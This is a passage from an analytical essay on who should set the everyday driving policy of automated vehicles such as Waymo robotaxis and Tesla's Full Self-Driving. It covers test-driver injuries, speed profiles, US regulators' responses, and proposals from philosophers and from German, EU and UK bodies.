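San Francisco residents have had similarly divided reactions since Waymo retuned its cars to disrupt traffic less. Bindley interviewed Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024 but used to avoid them for trips downtown. One had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Jeffries now takes them downtown and finds that they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or better. Her choice suggests that she accepts the new driving style, but she is only one passenger, and she also recalled thinking from the back seat that the car had come very close to another.

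Marc Schreiber, the pedestrian whom a Waymo startled on a crosswalk, preferred the cars when they followed the rules strictly. He and Jeffries may still agree on the facts. The setting that got her past the double-parked car may not be the one that led a car to startle him, so a company might be able to change one without changing the other.

Cossette Drossler doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that makes a complete stop in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around. But a friend told her of a Waymo that slowed at a junction without stopping, and she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge when that is safe. She says she makes rolling stops herself, but "only" when it's safe. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

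She has a reason to hold Waymo to a stricter standard than herself. A rolling stop is harmless only if the driver has correctly judged that nobody is there, and she has far more evidence about her own judgement than about Waymo's. Evidence about how reliably the cars detect people at quiet junctions might change her mind about the risk, but the rolling stop would still be illegal, and a pedestrian who feels safe only once the car has stopped would still feel unsafe.

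A journalist chose these three people, so their views don't indicate how opinion is divided across the city. Their different roles do show why a single approval rating would be hard to interpret. Jeffries spoke as a rider, Schreiber as a pedestrian and Drossler largely as a driver behind a Waymo, and only Jeffries's opinion affects Waymo's ride count.

### Injuries without a collision

Occupants can also be hurt when a car stops too hard. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records that employers had filed with the US workplace safety agency. According to Richman's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026), the records list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. The Chinese news report *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes 16 of them to Waymo's contractor and up to eight to Zoox, and says that collisions did not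 cause them. Most of the injuries followed hard braking or a sudden change of direction, and sprains, back pain and whiplash were typical.

Two stops that look alike from the driver's seat can be ethically quite different. According to Richman, one Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that a test driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days after a stop that nobody could explain. If the children were in danger, the first stop was right despite the injury. The second seems to have protected nobody, and better perception might have prevented it without harming anyone.

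Even a justified hard stop may have been avoidable if the car had slowed down a few seconds earlier. In the earlier example of a person stepping out 10 metres ahead, a car at 30 km/h had to brake at 6 metres per second squared to stop in time. At 20 km/h, it would need only about 2.1, which is close to comfortable, so the slower approach that protects the pedestrian also gives the passenger a gentler stop.

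Needless hard braking can also hurt people outside the car. 凤凰网 reports that the US road safety regulator began investigating Zoox in May 2024, after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists were hurt when they hit them from behind. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and the regulator later closed the case. But Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

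These people were employees, not paying passengers, and the software in their cars, which included modified Toyota Highlanders, was still being tested. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles with human operators.

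A rough calculation suggests that the number is not negligible. If the 16 Waymo injuries occurred over 20 million test miles, which is a guess, the rate would be 0.8 injuries per million miles, slightly above the 0.67 injury crashes per million in Waymo's driverless record. Some of the injuries happened in depots, and employers must record sprains that a taxi passenger would never report. But Waymo's crash figures leave out injuries that occur without a collision involving its car, so they would not include a passenger hurt by braking alone.

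Paying passengers also report sudden stops, along with wrong turns and crashes (Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*). Some of the most frightening rides involve too little caution. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 in May 2026 when it drove through the cones into a construction zone and sped up, with a highway patrol car in pursuit (Johns (2026), in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*).

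### How rejection changes a policy

A driver who must supervise an automated car can reject its decision by pressing a pedal or switching the system off. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* argued that comfort matters to safety because anxious or uncertain occupants are more likely to override the car. Another advised against harsh braking, which occupants may experience as a loss of control. Impatience can also lead drivers to take over, as experts predicted they would behind the slow cyclist.

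A cautious policy can protect pedestrians less than a milder one if drivers override it more often. Suppose a car slows to 20 km/h at blocked crosswalks, but impatient drivers override it on six passes out of ten and go through at 45 km/h. A pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead is then safe on only four passes in ten. If the car slowed to 28 km/h instead and no driver overrode it, it could stop in time on every pass.

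This is a good argument for testing policies with the drivers who will supervise them, but it means that the more often drivers override the car, the stronger the case for giving them what they want. The company can also see from each takeover exactly where its car annoyed the driver. If engineers tune the software to reduce takeovers, the policy will gradually come to reflect drivers' impatience, while pedestrians can't influence it in the same way because they can't override the car.

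A robotaxi passenger has much less control during the ride. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, blames cautious programming and the lack of an override for leaving passengers exposed to attack. It also describes a Waymo that turned left across oncoming traffic, frightening its passengers and making other drivers brake. Passengers who dislike how the car behaves in either situation can do little except stop using the service.

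Whether riders stay or leave is a slow and imprecise signal. If 1 per cent of riders left, Waymo would lose about 5,000 rides a week and would surely notice, but it could not tell from the number alone whether they objected to the braking, the waiting or the fare. The signal also reflects only what riders can feel. It should push the company towards smoother braking, which suits nearly everybody, but also towards shorter waits, which may suit fewer people.

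Riders who go back to human-driven cars will have more crashes. At an average of five miles each, those 5,000 rides come to 1.3 million miles a year. At the injury-crash rates in Waymo's comparison, covering those miles in human-driven cars would mean about four more injury crashes a year. A more assertive setting that kept those riders would therefore reduce injuries overall if it raised the whole fleet's injury rate by less than about 5 per cent.

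Crash records could not reliably detect an increase that small, so a company could wrongly believe it was below the limit. The calculation also counts all injuries equally. The crashes avoided would mostly have involved the former riders and the people they met on the road, while the added crashes might mainly injure pedestrians, who cannot respond by cancelling a ride.

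## Who should set the driving policy

If only riders put pressure on companies, it matters who chooses a car's settings. The choice could belong to the rider, the manufacturer or a public authority.

### The case for the passenger

An ethics setting lets an owner or passenger choose how the vehicle weighs their interests against other people's. In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar defended the idea using the example of an unavoidable crash. A child falls in front of a car at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compared an engineer who makes this choice in advance to a doctor who picks a treatment without asking the patient. Doctors' greater medical knowledge doesn't entitle them to make deeply personal decisions for their patients.

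In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed a device they called the "ethical knob". The car puts other people's lives first at one end of the dial, puts its passenger's life first at the other, and counts everyone equally in the middle. Part of their reasoning was that many legal systems excuse people who harm someone else to save themselves from immediate danger. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier is in no danger and may not have that excuse.

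Both arguments are much weaker in ordinary traffic. A patient who refuses treatment bears most of the consequences, but when a passenger tells the car to pass a blocked crosswalk at 35 km/h, most of the risk falls on whoever steps out. If the right to choose the setting depends on consent, the pedestrian has at least as good a claim to it as the passenger.

A better argument for passenger autonomy in everyday driving is that passengers know things nobody else does. Someone taking a sick relative to hospital has a reason to hurry that neither the manufacturer nor the government can see. Human drivers also already choose their own style within the law, and would lose something if a company chose it for them. But a car can't distinguish someone with a sick relative from someone who is always in a hurry.

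### Tesla's speed profiles

The closest thing to an ethical knob on sale is the choice of speed profile in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which needs a human driver to watch the road. Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lane more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lane even more often. According to the version 14 release notes, reproduced in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025), more assertive profiles also have higher maximum speeds.

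The manual describes only how the profiles affect speed and lane changes, so a driver who picks Hurry to pass lorries on a motorway can't learn from it whether the car will also accept shorter gaps at junctions or leave cyclists less room. The car keeps the chosen profile for the next trip, which may go past a school.

Version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving removed a control that let drivers choose how far above the limit the car could go. In Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* (2026), the site's editor describes being stopped by police in Quebec after the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, less than two minutes after the editor switched the system on in Standard mode. The editor accepted responsibility for the fine but wanted the old control back, set to 15 km/h over the limit. That setting would probably have avoided the ticket, but the car would still have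 been speeding. The complaint is therefore much more about who chooses the speed than about whether the speed is right for the street.

Tesla has no plans to restore the control. In August 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called a maximum speed set by the user "an anti pattern" and said Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences instead, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's AI lead doubles down on FSD's speed strategy*. Learned preferences would make the ethics setting harder to oversee, because a regulator can buy a car and test five named profiles but can't easily test a style that the software has inferred separately for each owner. The inferred style may not suit the owner either, since the students in the simulator study by Basu and colleagues wanted a more defensive car than their own driving suggested.

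### How US regulators have responded

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has dealt with selectable driving styles before. An earlier version of Tesla's FSD had profiles named Chill, Average and Assertive, and InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reports that the last two allowed rolling stops. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to enable this function in the profile settings. The car could then roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it had a good enough view, every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and it detected no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function.

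A larger recall followed in 2023. According to the notice, quoted in Fortune (2023), the software might not "adequately account for" a driver adjusting the speed to exceed the limit.

NHTSA's response to the newer profiles has been milder so far. In October 2025 it asked Tesla for information about Mad Max after drivers reported on social media that the mode could exceed speed limits. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) quotes the agency saying that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle.

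Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into traffic violations by about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved red lights or driving into opposing lanes, but the agency kept the option of considering other kinds of violation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the questions it sent Tesla that December, covers signals, signs, lane markings and railway crossings but not the profiles. According to Electrek, the investigation was still open in March 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have acted against the profiles since.

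The different treatment of rolling stops and speeding is hard to explain by any principle. In both cases a driver selected the setting and stayed legally responsible, and the rolling stop at least required the software to check that nobody was near. One practical difference is that Tesla had written the rolling stop as a separate function, which was easy to identify and remove, while the car's speed depends on its driving profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic.

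The appeal to a responsible driver won't work for driverless cars. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that on 9 October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The evidence so far is thin, mainly three links to videos. If the speeding allegation is true, the agency will have to judge the software's choice of speed.

### The case for one setting for everyone

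Writing about fatal crashes, Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that governments should impose a single ethics setting. Their main point was that letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, as in the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described. A mandatory setting that minimised total harm would therefore benefit even people who would have chosen a selfish one.

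The argument also applies when seconds and minutes are at stake. Suppose 100 people each have an automated car and meet one another equally often. An assertive setting saves its user 2 minutes a day and delays the other 99 people by a total of 3 minutes. The table shows how many minutes one of the 100 people gains or loses.

| | Everyone else conservative | Everyone else assertive |
|---|---|---|
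| This person conservative | 0 | −3 |
| This person assertive | +2 | −1 |

The assertive setting saves this person 2 minutes in either column. But when all 100 people choose it for that reason, each loses a minute a day. A considerate person who stays on the conservative setting while the others switch does worst of all, so even people who would happily cooperate have a reason to switch. A rule that kept everyone on the conservative setting would prevent that loss.

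The result depends on whether the assertive setting saves its user more time than it takes from others. If it saved the user 3 minutes and delayed others by a total of 2, everybody would be a minute better off if all cars used it, and a rule against it would be a mistake. The left turn with three cars queueing behind was such a case. Gogoll and Müller's reasoning therefore supports a mandatory setting only for manoeuvres in which other people lose more than the user gains, and identifying those manoeuvres requires measurement.

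Whether a rule benefits the people it restricts also depends on how many people ride. Suppose only 50 of the 100 people have cars and the rest walk, with the lost time still spread evenly over everybody. If all 50 riders choose the assertive setting, each gains 2 minutes and loses about 1.5 to the other riders, so they come out half a minute ahead. Each walker loses 1.5 minutes. The riders have no shared interest in a rule unless they make up more than two-thirds of the population. A rule would still be worth having, since the walkers lose about 76 minutes in total and the riders gain only 26. But Gogoll and Müller's most attractive claim, that the rule benefits the people it restricts, would no longer be true, and the case for the rule would have to rest on fairness to the walkers or on the total time saved.

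A government could charge for the assertive setting instead of banning it. If the fee for each use matched the value of the 3 minutes it takes from others, people would mostly save it for emergencies. But the well-off could afford to use it every morning, and pedestrians who had to wait for them would get none of the money unless the government passed it on.

### Choice within a legal band

A natural compromise is to let passengers choose a setting within legal limits. This would rule out the worst settings and leave room for differences in taste, but the dilemma would remain because both settings in the example could be lawful. If tighter limits meant that the assertive setting saved 1 minute and delayed others by 1.5 minutes, the loss would halve to 30 seconds each, but everyone would still have a reason to choose the most assertive setting allowed. A regulator should therefore set the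 upper limit at a level of assertiveness it would accept from every car.

The speed limit also has to be built into the software. On the road in Quebec, the legal limit was 50 km/h, the police usually tolerated 10 to 20 km/h more by the editor's account, and the Standard driving profile exceeded both. A fine penalizes one driver after the car has sped, and leaves the setting unchanged on every other car.

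Companies may also ask regulators to permit a wider range of driving behaviour. In *Article 39*, its submission to European regulators, Tesla requests an exemption that would let the system exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. Its evidence is 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which the car was already over the limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This is good evidence that the car kept pace with other drivers, but not evidence that the speed was safe for somebody waiting to cross. Tesla did at least ask first and publish its reasons, which gives a regulator a proposal to accept or reject, whereas the American profiles drew questions after their release.

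Limits on what passengers can choose would work better if they depended on who each choice affects. How sharply the car takes a bend on an empty road mostly affects the passenger, as does choosing a longer route with fewer turns, but the car's speed past a blocked crosswalk also affects pedestrians. Tesla's profiles set speed and lane changes together, so they can't give the passenger control over only one of them.

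### What manufacturers know and what they gain

Manufacturers have the best information. They can replay a million left turns, see how changing one parameter affects the rest, and correct a mistake across the fleet within days. An official who ordered every car to creep past blocked crosswalks might not foresee that some planning software would get stuck there, as Thornton's did in simulation.

Liability gives a company some reason to use this knowledge well, but only for harms people can sue over. Suppose an assertive setting leads to one extra injury in 10 million rides, and each injury costs the company $500,000, or 5 cents a ride. Suppose the setting also holds up other people for a total of 30 seconds a ride, which is worth about 11 cents at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.30 an hour. Nobody sues over 30 seconds, so the company pays 5 cents of a 16-cent cost. If faster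 trips earn it 8 cents a ride, it will profit from a setting that does more harm than good.

In a supervised car, even that incentive is weaker, because Tesla decides what Standard means and can change it in an update, but the driver pays the fines and may bear some or all of the blame for a crash. Tesla also has an interest in making speed attractive. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that, shortly before NHTSA asked about Mad Max, Tesla reposted a social media post that described the mode weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace". A company in this position is a poor judge of driving policies, though it can provide good evidence about them.

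### Disagreement that calls for politics

Himmelreich gives a different reason for public authority in the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*. Himmelreich objects that trolley cases call for each person's private judgment about what is right. People reasonably disagree about that, as they do about abortion, and politics exists to deal with such disagreement. Himmelreich therefore thinks society as a whole has to address trade-offs about risk and standards of safety.

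The case for setting driving policy publicly is that the parent who lives on the street and the passenger who is late for work can't each have their own speed past the same parked van. Disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, since people also disagree about religion, and the usual liberal answer is to let each person decide. On the road, one speed will prevail, and whoever loses is owed a better reason than that a stranger or a product manager preferred it. A public decision gives the losers a say beforehand and a way to reopen the question later. This argument is strongest where a policy burdens people outside the car, and it doesn't justify regulating how gently the car brakes on an empty road.

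A public authority may also weigh effects that nobody else has a reason to count. Himmelreich worries that automated cars will make public transport costlier and deepen existing inequalities. A robotaxi company would have little reason to count the harm to public transport, because it would gain from riders who left the buses.

Political decisions have biases too. Children can't vote, visitors can't vote where they are visiting, and a council elected mainly by motorists might choose assertive cars. Officials also depend on companies for technical information, and they can't rewrite a regulation every time the software changes. They could avoid some of these problems by regulating results, such as how long pedestrians wait and how close the closest passes are, and letting companies choose the settings that achieve them.

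### What official bodies have said

Official statements about automated driving are best known for their positions on crashes, but some also cover routine driving. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules. One, which attracted much of the attention, forbids choosing crash victims by age or sex. Another requires developers to make vehicles drive defensively, anticipate danger and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This rule clearly favours the pedestrian at the blocked crosswalk, but it doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable.

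In 2020, an expert group convened by the European Commission made 20 recommendations, which *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) summarises. The group recommended that automated vehicles cause less harm than conventional driving does, and that regulators consider carefully when a vehicle may break a traffic rule. It also recommended that cars adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users, so that pedestrians and cyclists don't have to adapt to the cars. Himmelreich makes a similar point by comparing proposals to put transponders on bicycles with a clothes shop telling its customers to lose weight because it can't tailor to certain sizes.

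Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is legally binding, unlike the German code and the European report. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while it drives itself. In Britain, therefore, the company that chose the speed would be responsible for it, unlike in the Quebec case.

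The Act leaves much of the meaning of "acceptably" to a statement of safety principles that the transport secretary must prepare, consult on and lay before Parliament. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In the summer of 2025, the government called for evidence on what the principles should contain. It planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

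Like the UN's reference driver, the "careful and competent driver" standard leaves driving style largely open. Another concept in British law fits driving style better. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to inconvenience other people by driving without reasonable consideration for them. An automated vehicle that must drive legally presumably has to meet this standard too. If the safety principles defined reasonable consideration at a crosswalk or behind a cyclist, they would answer questions that the German and European documents left open.

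### What the British public wants

To find out what people would want such principles to contain, Reed and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus. They wanted to give some "democratic legitimacy" to an ethical goal function, the kind of formula that Gros and colleagues later worked on. Safety, legality and trust ranked highest among eight values that the vehicle might serve, and cost ranked last.

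The answers also pointed to several "red lines". Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally and take no risks to save time or money. They may share data with bodies such as insurers and the police, provided this is transparent and complies with privacy law.

Two of these sensible demands can't guide a planner as they stand. All driving accepts some risk to save time, but the red line rules out asking how much risk is acceptable. "Protect all road users equally" could mean giving everyone the same weight (path B in the cyclist example) or exposing everyone to the same risk (path C), so people who agree with it may still disagree about where the car should drive.

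The workshops and the survey also seemed to conflict. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents wanted the vehicle to break a rule if the alternative was a collision that injured someone. Reed and colleagues call for more research on the difference and suggest that people may have understood the scenarios differently. The two answers are compatible if the workshop participants had ordinary driving in mind, and neither supports crossing a double line because the passenger is late. Together they come close to the priorities D'Amato and colleagues proposed, in which a car follows every explicit rule unless a collision is imminent.

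The study used a bus, which suited questions about what people want from a shared service. But a bus has no owner who might want it to hurry, so the study couldn't show whether the same people would keep to these priorities when buying a car. Reed and colleagues suggest showing people simulated vehicles in tightly controlled scenarios and asking which behaviour is acceptable. This could produce quantitative data, especially if each participant saw the same encounter from inside the vehicle and from the kerb.

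### Dividing the decision

Passengers, manufacturers and public authorities could each set part of the driving policy. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, propose three levels, with national regulations at the top, manufacturers' policies below them and buyers' moral attitudes at the bottom. They focus on unavoidable crashes but intend the scheme to cover other situations too. They argue in part that buyers who have no say may reject the technology, and that communities may refuse to admit cars that always protect their passengers.

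They also give an example of why some decisions should be made at the national level. If every car in an unavoidable crash hit the best-protected person, motorcyclists would have a reason to stop wearing helmets. The same could happen in ordinary traffic if cars passed cyclists with helmets more closely than those without. No single buyer would cause or notice this effect, but a national policy could prevent it.

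National rules might set the maximum speed past a blocked crosswalk and the minimum room a car must leave a cyclist. Manufacturers could choose which gaps in traffic their cars accept, within published limits, and buyers could decide how gently the car corners and how much following distance it keeps beyond the legal minimum. California's notices of noncompliance already link government and manufacturers, since a public authority reviews what a company's software did.

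The scheme gives buyers their own level of decision-making, while people outside the car have a say only as citizens, at the top level. Someone who cycles to work among robotaxis every day has as much at stake as most robotaxi passengers but cannot choose a driving profile. A city could give residents a comparable choice by letting them request a more conservative setting for their own street. Fleet software can already vary driving style by location, so the main obstacle would be deciding how many residents must request the change.
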